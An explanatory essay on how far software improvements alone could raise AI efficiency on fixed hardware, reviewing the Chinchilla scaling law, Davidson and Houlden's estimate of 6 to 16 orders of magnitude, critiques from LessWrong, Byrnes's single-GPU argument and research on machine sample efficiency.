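# How far software alone can improve AI: ceilings on algorithmic efficiency and what they mean for rivals

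## What a ceiling on software efficiency means

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can improve their systems by using more computation or by making better use of what they already have. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was mostly its predecessor GPT-2 with far more computation and training text. The move from older recurrent networks to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, was an advance in software. In this field, "software" means everything apart from more or better chips, including network designs, training methods, training data, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and the tools and prompts wrapped around the finished model.

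Suppose AI systems take over the research that produces better software. Better software makes these systems more capable, or lets more of them run on the same chips, and they then find further improvements. If the stock of chips stays fixed, this is a software-only loop. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for a loop of this kind that speeds up as it goes.

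Eth and Davidson assume a fixed stock of chips to see what software could do alone, and they point out that real progress would be faster if hardware kept growing. It makes sense to consider software separately because the other routes are slower. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops besides the software one. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more of them. Making chips takes factories and machinery, whereas a developer can use a better training method on the machines it already owns. Holding the stock of chips fixed also raises the question of where the process ends. Davidson and colleagues describe accelerating growth as always part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as the system nears some limit. For the software-only loop, that limit is the ceiling, the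 most that software could ever get out of a given stock of chips.

### Effective compute

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each one a multiplication or addition of two numbers. They use effective compute to put better software and more chips on a common scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the physical computation spent on training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software.

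Suppose a data centre can use 10^26 FLOP for one training run, and its owner finds software that makes training ten times as efficient. The chips still perform 10^26 operations, but the resulting model is as good as one that would have needed 10^27 under the old software. Effective compute has therefore risen tenfold, or by one order of magnitude. The owner could instead save money by training a model only as good as the last one with 10^25 FLOP, which would leave the machines free for nine tenths of the time.

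That example concerns training efficiency, which is how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Inference efficiency is how little computation it takes to run the trained model. It matters a good deal in a software-only loop because the researchers are copies of a model, so a tenfold gain in inference efficiency lets the same data centre run ten times as many of them.

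Training efficiency and inference efficiency need not improve together. If researchers find a way to make a model ten times smaller with no loss of ability, each copy costs a tenth as much to run. Eth and Davidson calculate that training becomes about a hundred times cheaper, because the smaller model needs a tenth as much text and a tenth of the computation for each piece. Other methods cut only the running cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits most of the recent gains in inference efficiency to one of these, distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Someone has to pay for the large model first, so a cheap model is poor evidence of how cheaply anyone could have reached the same ability from scratch.

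### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learned from. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

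$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The last term is the loss added by the limited amount of training data, and it shrinks as D grows.

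The constants in the original paper were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and found that the original fit had stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. The split between size and data that gives the lowest error is called compute-optimal. It occurs where α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. Since α and β are nearly the same, the two penalties are about equal at that point, and size and data should grow by about the same factor as the budget increases. A budget ten times larger calls for a model a little over three times larger, trained on a little over three times as much text.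 At the scale of Chinchilla, the corrected constants give about 20 tokens per parameter.

Most large models of the time were nowhere near this. Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory, DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and had seen only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues spent about the same computation on Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size and read more than four times as much. The corrected formula shows where the improvement came from:

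| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Despite the small difference in loss, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0%. It was also much cheaper to run. "Optimal" here refers only to training cost, so a developer who expects heavy use has reason to train an even smaller model on more data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that many open models are smaller than the formula's optimum because their developers also counted the cost of running them.

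The constants describe transformers trained in a particular way on a particular kind of text. Better software changes the constants, or makes each parameter and each token count for more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) treats efficiency gains as growth in "effective parameters" and "effective data", which together make up the growth in effective compute. A scaling law can therefore predict the gains from adding chips with today's software, but not how far researchers could still improve the software. Even the floor E limits only how well a model can predict the next token of ordinary text, not its ability at, say, mathematics.

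### Downward and upward gains

The data centre owner above could get a model of the same ability with less computation, called a downward gain, or a more capable model with the same computation, called an upward gain.

As an example of a downward gain, Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. For an upward gain, Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of computation to train, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU.

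The gain from a software improvement can be measured downward, as the computation saved in matching an old result, or upward, as the extra computation the older method would need to match the new one. The two measures agree only if the improvement is worth the same factor at every scale, though the idea of effective compute encourages treating them as one quantity. In the Chinchilla case they differ widely. On the corrected constants, a compute-optimal run could match Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's computation, a downward gain of two. Reaching Chinchilla's loss by the older practice of leaving the data at 300 billion tokens and enlarging the model would have taken some 2.2 trillion parameters and about seven times Chinchilla's computation, an upward gain of seven.

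If the old method is limited to 300 billion tokens of data, no model of any size gets below a loss of about 1.95. A compute-optimal run reaches that loss with roughly three times Gopher's compute. Beyond that point the upward gain is infinite, because no amount of compute would let the old method catch up. These calculations stretch the formula well beyond the models it was fitted to, and a developer with that much compute would presumably have looked for more text. A very large upward gain in effective compute may therefore reflect the weakness of the old software as much as the strength of the new.

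Upward gains are also harder to measure. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* makes much the same distinction, between catching up with an ability that somebody has already reached and pushing the frontier forward. One can measure catching up by looking up how much computation each successive model used. Measuring progress at the frontier requires an estimate of what the old methods would have achieved with an amount of computation that nobody tried them with.

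The two kinds of gain can have quite different ceilings. Downward gains, which get the same performance from less compute, have a clear limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes for a rough calculation that the first system able to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train. Cutting that by 28 orders of magnitude would leave a single operation, so the true limit must come long before then. No software will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a pocket calculator. Upward gains, which get more performance from the same compute, have no such obvious limit. A large data centre performs vastly more operations than a calculator, and the calculator's limits are no reason to think that present software gets the most out of the data centre. Forethought therefore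 presents its estimate of the remaining room, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, as an upward figure and expects the downward one to be much smaller.

The ceiling on upward gains affects how capable the best-equipped developer can become, while the ceiling on downward gains affects who else can follow. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, warns that rules based on counting chips would fail if it became possible to train dangerous models on a single consumer graphics card.

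### Why there must be a ceiling

Software running on a fixed stock of chips can only get so good, as Eth and Davidson argue in a footnote. The chips have a fixed amount of memory, and a program, together with any data it carries, is a pattern of bits in that memory. The number of possible patterns is enormous but finite. One gigabyte, for example, holds eight billion bits, so it has 2 to the power of eight billion possible patterns, a number about 2.4 billion digits long. If every possible program were scored on a given test of ability within a given time limit, there would be a highest score, and no amount of research could beat it on the same chips.

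The argument is sound but nearly useless for forecasting. It applies equally to a pocket calculator, whose best program is still feeble, and to the largest data centre in the world. It would hold whether today's software were within one per cent of the best possible or a trillion times less efficient. The number of possible programs doesn't help either, since almost all of them do nothing of interest and the count doesn't show how good the best one is. There are also too many programs to try them all, so we may never find the best one. Eth and Davidson allow that other limits may lie well below this one, or that progress may slow long before reaching it.

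Locating the ceiling takes a different kind of evidence, and people who have weighed it hold four different views. Forethought, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), places the ceiling about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute above today's software, and possibly higher. A bolder view is that a much better learning algorithm, of the kind the brain may already use, would let a single gaming graphics card run human-level AI. A more cautious view puts the ceiling close to what seems possible given how much computation and experience the brain uses. The fourth view is that fixed hardware lowers the ceiling. It relies on the finding in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gains came from a few changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computation used.

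## The estimate that software can still improve a millionfold or far more

In August 2025, Davidson and a colleague, Houlden, published an estimate at Forethought that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient, or between a million and ten thousand trillion times. It is the most detailed attempt to measure the distance to the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden use the human brain as an intermediate benchmark because researchers can estimate how much computation it performs while a person grows up, and we know roughly what an adult brain can do. They first ask how much software must improve before machines learn as efficiently as people, and then how much more efficiently than people a learner could learn.

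They measure the remaining improvement from the day a developer first has AI that can do all of its research. By their definition, such AI could replace each of the company's researchers with 30 copies of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Software will have improved a good deal by then, so 2025 software is further from the ceiling. In a variant that starts from 2025, they add three orders of magnitude for the progress in between and get 9 to 19 orders of magnitude.

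### From machines to the brain

Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher will take 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could manage by the end of the decade. They use 10^24 FLOP for a person's learning up to the age of 30, which assumes that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. On these figures, software would have to become 10,000 times more efficient for the machine to learn with as little computation as a person. They credit the argument to the researcher Carl Shulman.

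Comparing the compute needed to train a machine and a human makes sense only if the two end up about equally useful. Davidson and Houlden assume that one operation in the trained machine is worth as much to AI research as one in an expert's brain, because this fits their definition of an automated researcher. For example, suppose a company with 1,000 researchers has chips that perform 10^21 operations a second. That is enough to match a million brains, or 1,000 per researcher, which is close to the 900 needed for 30 copies of each researcher at 30 times human speed. The same chips would take about four months to train the model.

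None of these figures is firm, so the estimated gap ranges from two to six orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in the assumed training compute widens it by one order of magnitude. If a developer automated its research with a model trained on only 10^26 FLOP, the gap to the brain would shrink to two orders of magnitude, the bottom of the range, because developers would already have made some of the possible software improvements.

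It is also uncertain whether anybody will find the software to close the gap. The brain proves that an efficient learning algorithm exists, though it runs on very different hardware. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a related measure, sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs. It is unclear how much language models have improved on this measure. Forethought is unsure whether models trained from scratch will ever match people, but still expects AI to do so, if necessary by other routes, such as models that learn as they work from text they have just processed.

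### Seven ways to improve on the brain

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which a learner could be more efficient than a person. Three concern the data a brain learns from, and the largest of these is learning from more data. By the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a brain gets far too little experience in a lifetime for its number of connections. Besiroglu, who had refitted the Chinchilla formula, calculated that a better balance between experience and connections would reduce the computation needed by 4.5 orders of magnitude, or about 30,000 times. Animals don't live long enough to reach that balance. But the brain may follow a quite different rule from language models, so Davidson and Houlden give a range of 10 to 100,000 times for the gain.

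Much of a person's experience also has little to do with AI research. An expert in machine learning spent at most eight hours a day on focused study, and some of those hours went to subjects like poetry and history. A machine could study the right subject around the clock. The extra hours alone give a factor of 3, and the estimate goes up to 10. But some of a person's other hours are useful too, because a small child who learns how objects fall and what other people want is learning things a researcher will need later.

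The learning material could also be better. People learn much faster from an outstanding teacher who orders and presents a subject carefully. AI could prepare all of a learner's material with that care, and could eventually add demonstrations of work better than any human's. The paper's estimate for this gain is a factor of 3 to 300.

One reader of the version on LessWrong, a discussion forum, doubted that AI researchers could keep finding better data. The reader argued that much recent progress came from using up text that people had already written, and that there is no second internet to use next. Davidson agreed that the treatment of data was one of the biggest weaknesses of his model. He answered that AI systems would have to make their own data, and that they might do this well, because internet text is poorly suited to teaching a model the tasks that matter.

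A year later Forethought returned to the problem. Developers now improve their data largely by extracting what people already know. They filter out poor text, pay experts to record demonstrations, and build exercises out of real software. Once models outperform the experts, there is nothing left to extract, and AI must create better examples than any that exist, partly by thinking longer about each one. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. With a fixed stock of chips, however, computation used to make data is unavailable for training, which would offset part of any gain from better data.

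The other four ways concern the brain's algorithm and the way people work together. Biology constrains the brain's algorithm. Signals travel slowly between distant regions, and a brain cannot reuse one set of connections somewhere else, as a transformer does when it applies the same weights to every token. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, adjusts itself using only what happens nearby, while the standard method of training a neural network works out how every parameter contributed to an error and corrects them all together. Davidson and Houlden guess that freedom from such constraints yields a gain of 3 to 100 times. But they also note that chips have constraints of their own, such as memory access, and that evolution could shape the brain's hardware and algorithm to fit each other, which a software-only loop cannot do.

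People also differ widely in ability, which suggests that evolution has not settled on the best possible brain. Combining the most favourable mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. By a rough calculation in a footnote, doubling the computation in a person's lifetime learning corresponds to about 30 IQ points, so 100 points would take a little over three doublings, or a factor of ten. The range for this factor is 3 to 10. The conversion is a long extrapolation, because IQ scores compare people with one another and nobody has ever been 100 points above the most intelligent people.

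The estimate includes a further factor of 3 to 30 for fundamentally better learning rules. Evolution searches blindly and can get stuck with poor designs, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up again, ending close to where it began. The brain's learning algorithm also has to fit into the human genome, which holds at most about 10^9 bits, while AI could write far more complicated algorithms. In the limit, AI could write knowledge directly into a system instead of having the system learn it. That stretches the idea of efficient learning, since somebody would first have to work out the knowledge.

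The last item is coordination, with an estimated gain of 3 to 10 times. People have to explain things to each other in words, while copies of a model could exchange the lists of numbers that make up their internal states. This might make a large team much more capable, but unlike the other gains, it would not reduce the compute needed to train any one model.

### How seven factors become ten orders of magnitude

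| Source of improvement | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 times | The Chinchilla formula, applied to the brain |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 times | Hours a day that a person spends on focused study |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | Guesses |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3 to 100 times | Guesses |
| The best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | A rough link between computation and IQ |
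| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 times | Guesses |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | Guesses |

Multiplying the lower ends gives about 7,300, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the upper ends gives about 9 × 10^13, or roughly 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the top to 10 because 14 seems extremely high to them and they may have counted some gains twice. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between machines and the brain gives the total of 6 to 16.

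The estimate may count some gains twice. A learner with better data probably needs less of it, so the first and third rows overlap. Training methods that adjust the whole network together could count either as avoiding a biological constraint or as a better learning rule.

The size of the cut is harder to defend. The authors first published the product of the upper ends as twelve orders of magnitude. The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out on LessWrong that it was fourteen. Davidson corrected the product but, for the time being, left the final figure at ten. The allowance for overlap and implausibility therefore grew from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000 without any new argument.

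Multiplying all the upper ends exaggerates the spread, because it assumes that every factor turns out as large as possible. If the seven factors are instead independent, and every value within a range is equally likely when measured in orders of magnitude, the total averages about nine orders of magnitude and has a 90% chance of lying between 6.6 and 11.2. A cap of ten then seems reasonable, but the lower end of four looks too pessimistic. The middle of the paper's range, seven, is two orders of magnitude below what its own factors imply, and only a good deal of overlap between the factors would justify it. The calculation also assumes that the ranges are sound, and people who guess too high or too low on one factor may well do the same on the rest.

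The estimate also mixes two kinds of gain. The paper presents its total as an upward gain, meaning more ability from the same computation, but its two largest ingredients started as downward gains, meaning the same ability from less computation. These are the gap between machines and the brain, and the 4.5 orders of magnitude for the brain's shortage of data. Adding them to an upward total assumes that each is worth the same factor in both directions, yet Gopher and Chinchilla show that the two measures can differ a great deal even for a single, well-understood improvement. The top of the range would be absurd as a downward gain. Ten orders of magnitude below 10^24 FLOP is 10^14 FLOP, which a brain performs in a tenth of a second on the paper's own figure, and nobody supposes that a machine could learn with so little computation what a person learns in 30 years.

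### Two related figures

The figure of twelve orders of magnitude comes from a shorter research note that Forethought published in March 2025. Forethought wrote it well before OpenAI released a model called GPT-6, and assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That put GPT-6 at 10^29 FLOP, five orders of magnitude above human learning. Forethought then added Davidson and Houlden's range of four to ten orders of magnitude for possible improvement beyond the brain's efficiency, which gives a total of 9 to 15, with twelve as the midpoint. It said that gains other than training efficiency would raise the figure somewhat, and described the note as rough work in which it had less confidence than usual.

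MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people. In a footnote, they derive this figure from the same comparison of 10^24 FLOP for a person with 10^29 for a future GPT-6, which they assume would be as capable as a person. The figure is therefore not a measurement of existing models, though it reads like one.

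The three figures all rest on the same estimate of how much computation human learning takes and on a guess about how much a future model's training will take. They are therefore not independent evidence, and their agreement should not make anyone more confident. The note also takes its figure for how far software could improve beyond the brain's efficiency directly from Davidson and Houlden. If the brain performs a hundred times more computation than they assume, all three figures are a hundred times too high.

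MacAskill and Moorhouse make a much weaker claim about how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency. They think it likely that the best algorithms, on equally powerful hardware, would be far more than ten times as efficient as a brain at most tasks. That is compatible with four to ten orders of magnitude, but also with two. They also distinguish the ceiling from the point where progress stops, since a feedback loop could run into diminishing returns anywhere on the way up. If it were equally likely to stop at any doubling, the expected gain would be half the distance to the ceiling in orders of magnitude, so a ceiling twelve orders away would suggest a gain of about six. In their fast scenario, software improves by a factor of 10^9 over a decade, compared with 1,000 without a feedback loop.

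### Why 30 and not three million?

The sharpest criticism on LessWrong came from a reader who could not see how the authors had chosen their ranges. The reader asked why better learning rules were estimated to give a gain of 3 to 30 times, and not 300 or three million. As far as the reader could tell, known physical limits, such as Landauer's limit on the energy computation needs, barely narrow the range.

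Davidson replied that the critic had found the weakest part of the estimate. He had interviewed people about how learning could become more efficient than it is in the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. One reviewer pointed out that the list could be missing fundamental improvements. Davidson agreed, and added the factor of 3 to 30 as a placeholder for improvements nobody had thought of, so that omitting them would not bias the total downward. He called this factor "especially ungrounded", and conceded that the uncertainty about the ceiling was much larger than the range in his model.

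He named three other factors where a reader can roughly see how he arrived at the number: the shortage of data, its relevance, and the variation between people. These multiply to between two and seven orders of magnitude. The four that rest on guesses multiply to the same range, so about half of the estimate comes from calculation and half from interviews. The number for the shortage of data, the largest factor, is only loosely calculated, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to language models and not to brains.

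The critic also argued that simulations and formal growth models would lead people to overrate the evidence, when the paper offered none about the limits that decide how far progress can go. Davidson responded by removing the word "exactly" from his description of the paper's aim and adding warnings about guesswork, including one that some factors could plausibly exceed their upper ends. But he did not accept that the paper contained no evidence, because the interviewees might have identified no important way to improve on the brain, and they identified several. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the brain is close to the ceiling. It is a weaker defence of the numbers, because people asked for possible improvements will usually think of some, and a list of plausible mechanisms doesn't show how much each would help.

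Finnveden thought the authors had been too quick to call fourteen orders of magnitude extremely high, because the question is what arbitrarily advanced technology could do, and we have no experience of that. He added that large gains do happen, such as the fall of about eight orders of magnitude in the cost of a transistor between 1969 and 2005, though he admitted to having picked a favourable example. Davidson answered that transistors had started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, while the gains in question start from the brain. By his rough figures, Landauer's limit means that ordinary computing could be at most about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than the brain.

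The paper cites the historical record as a reason to doubt its own estimate. The largest efficiency gain it could cite from Epoch AI was two orders of magnitude in three years, for models as good as GPT-2, and it forecasts at least three times as many orders of magnitude. Finnveden objected that the GPT-2 figure is a downward gain, where everyone expects less room for improvement. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case against a high ceiling, and said he knew of no data on upward gains. He considered raising the upper limit on improvement beyond the brain from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, which he called reasonable, although it seemed too high to him. That would raise the top of the whole range from 16 orders of magnitude to 22. The evidence constrains the upper end so loosely that a single exchange of comments could move it by a factor of a million.

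### One number for all software

One reader, who had worked on nearly every aspect of AI software, objected instead to treating it all as one quantity. This reader wanted at least to separate a system's efficiency from its quality, and perhaps training from running as well. Gains also do not simply accumulate, because an insight that helps at one scale may be useless in a system ten or a hundred times larger.

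Davidson and Houlden use a common unit for software improvements, counting software as doubled when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the model would. This is simple to apply when a change lets a model run on less compute. When a change makes the model more intelligent, they need an exchange rate between ability and number of copies, and theirs is uncertain. Replying to another commenter, Davidson worked out that his assumptions imply that ten times the effective training compute makes research go four times as fast. When he used a survey of AI researchers and a colleague's estimate of what it takes to improve a model, he got 2.2 times. Over ten orders of magnitude, the first rate compounds to a millionfold speed-up and the second to about 2,700-fold. So even if we knew exactly how far away the ceiling was, we would not know how capable an AI system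 at the ceiling would be.

Other models of this kind share the problem. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that recent work has often tracked the efficiency of AI rather than its intelligence, which avoids the very hard question of how to measure intelligence. Such a model describes an explosion in the amount of research labour. Ord treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that would help more. Similarly, the ceiling limits how many human-level researchers a data centre can run, but not how good its best researcher could be.

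## The dispute over whether the brain runs a much better algorithm

In Davidson and Houlden's central case, four orders of magnitude come from catching up with the brain. They left open whether anybody would find software that learns as efficiently as a person does, and other writers disagree about whether there is any to find. Some think the brain runs a simple, undiscovered algorithm, and that a machine running it would need far less data and computation than today's models. Others think most of the brain's advantage comes from unfair comparisons, and the rest from doing more computation on each piece of experience.

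### The case for a single graphics card

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in order to make future AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he regards as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to add to them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with brains of this same design.

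Byrnes expects future AI to be as adaptable as people, who can get much better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone redesigning their brains first. Developers now do a good deal of work to fit AI to each new kind of task. Byrnes thinks this work will become unnecessary, whereas many people expect AI to take it over.

Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. Imitation teaches them a lot quickly, but Byrnes thinks it stops helping near the limit of what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on text without grammar would never produce grammar. The brain also keeps learning throughout life. In his view it uses model-based reinforcement learning, which means it learns from rewards with the help of an internal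 model that predicts what an action would lead to.

If the algorithm is that different, today's scaling laws are a poor guide to how much compute it would need. Recurrent networks and transformers already follow different scaling curves. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI running at human speed will need "one consumer gaming GPU", and that the same GPU will be enough to train it from scratch. He estimates that training will take a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. Measured against GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

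Byrnes also thinks that once brain-like AI does anything impressive that language models can't, 0 to 30 person-years of research would make it far better than people at almost everything. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that an early version would probably be about a thousand times less efficient than the brain. The commenter expected somebody to run it on a large cluster and automate much of AI research with it more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming card. Another argued that because evolution works by small steps, the brain's algorithm probably combines many innovations that were each useful alone. Byrnes answered that a partial version might work and still do nothing that language models don't already do better, so the first impressive version would be nearly complete. He also doesn't treat the steady progress of language models as a guide. He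 argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this progress is partly an illusion, and he attributes the rest mainly to language models' reliance on data and computation, which a brain-like algorithm wouldn't share.

Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though no one has found it yet. He points out that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did, and that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. One of his examples is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He expects language models to be only handy tools in the search for the new algorithm. If he is wrong, a software-only loop might find it even if people never did.

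### The arithmetic behind the card

Byrnes had set out his reasons in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75% chance that one Nvidia RTX 4090, then a top gaming card, could run AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, after researchers had spent about three years improving the algorithm.

Byrnes starts from 10^13 to 10^14 signals crossing the brain's synapses each second and counts each as one FLOP. He then allows for the difference between running an algorithm and simulating the machine that runs it. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, which takes far more work. A programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could similarly leave out most of what neurons do. Byrnes would divide the estimate by perhaps 100 to account for this, though he admits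 he doesn't justify that number. He settles on 10^14 FLOP a second as a very conservative upper limit, which is slightly more than the card's 8.3 × 10^13.

Memory is a weaker point. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which would not fit. He didn't change his probabilities, because he had already allowed for errors of this kind.

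To compare training with use, he notes that an engineer's brain does about 20 times as much computation in twenty years of growing up as in one year of work. For language models, he quotes an estimate of several hundred million for this ratio. If a brain-like AI had the brain's ratio, anyone who could run it could also train it.

The claim about training on one card is still optimistic. At the speed Byrnes gives for the RTX 4090, 2 × 10^22 FLOP would take nearly eight years. His estimate of "many months" would require either the card's top speed for low-precision arithmetic, around 10^15 operations a second, or a good part of his unexplained factor of 100. He expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips instead and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten such chips are cheap to rent and almost impossible to track, so the practical consequence would be much the same as if one card were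 enough.

Byrnes doesn't think software could do much better than the brain with the same computation. Dropping functions irrelevant to research, such as the sense of smell, might save a factor of two, but he is skeptical that evolution left orders of magnitude unused. He sees plenty of room for AI to outdo people, but partly through more neurons and higher speed, which require more computation. His view therefore fits badly with Davidson and Houlden's further four to ten orders of magnitude, although he is much bolder than they are about how little computation a machine would need to match a person.

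### How much of the gap survives a fair comparison

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, defends the opposite position, on the grounds that the usual comparisons between people and machines leave out what people have already learned. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, played the equivalent of 13,300 years against itself to reach the top rank. Companies train self-driving systems on billions of miles, while a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. But the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, whereas a new network starts from random numbers.

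In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the clues that people use without noticing from a simple platform game. Some versions replaced meaningful objects, such as keys and monsters, with plain blocks. Others used textures to hide which surfaces a player could stand on, or turned the whole game on its side. When the researchers hid the main visual clues about objects all at once, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many players said they had fallen back on memorising moves. A learning program driven by curiosity, tested on a smaller game, barely slowed down when the objects lost their meaning, because it had never used that meaning.

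Prior knowledge therefore reduced the learning people needed in this game by more than a factor of ten, and probably by much more, since people could still use their understanding of space, cause and effect even in the hardest version. The result doesn't show how efficiently people acquired that knowledge. But trained models also learn quickly when they have prior knowledge to build on. A language model can often use a new notation after seeing a single example.

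Some of what people bring to a task comes from evolution, perhaps including built-in rewards such as curiosity. Artificial curiosity helps machines too. Agent57, a program that rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark. The essay treats such rewards as a real but partial explanation, and warns that developers would have to spend computation rediscovering the more elaborate ones.

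The author doubts that the brain owes much to a better rule for adjusting its connections. Neuroscientists have proposed several rules that real neurons could follow, but none matches the standard method for training networks on graphics chips. Researchers have also spent over a decade looking for improvements to that method and found only modest ones.

### Learning more from each example

Machines can already learn some things from very little experience. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns a model of a game, uses it to look ahead before each move, and goes back over old experience as that model improves. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its mean score was 2.43 times the human level and its median score was 1.29 times.

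The program's scores varied widely around the average. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. It scored 112,000 in Crazy Climber, where people score 36,000, but only 100 in Private Eye, where they score about 70,000. It does worst in games where rewards are rare and take a lot of exploring to find. These are the games where it helps to know beforehand what a key or a ladder is for.

Dreamer 4, a 2025 system by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, learned to simulate Minecraft, a game of exploring and building, from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised inside its own simulation. It was the first system to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of successive decisions, without any practice in the real game, and it did much better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. It still learned most of what it would have learned from the full data when the players' key presses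 were included for only 100 of the 2,500 hours.

The main training methods for language models have nothing quite like this imagined practice, and nobody has demonstrated a simulation of the world general enough for them to practise in. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* predicts that such a simulation would help a good deal but would require extra computation. A learner that imagines a thousand games for every real one needs fewer real games, but it has to compute all the imagined ones.

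Two experiments with text show the same trade, and a partial exception to it. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched a body of text for pairs of related documents and trained a model to write one member of a pair from the other. They then added new documents written by this model to the training data. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained this way on up to a trillion tokens, did better than models that reread the original text. They achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. Finding the pairs, training the extra model and generating the new documents all take computation beyond the main training run.

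The exception comes from Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a language model on cellular automata before training it on text. Cellular automata are grids of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. Each sequence followed a different random rule, which the model had to infer from the earlier part of the sequence. After 160 million tokens of this, the model learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast and ended with up to 6% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Starting with ten times as many tokens of web text instead helped less. The method saves both data and computation, but by less than a factor of two.

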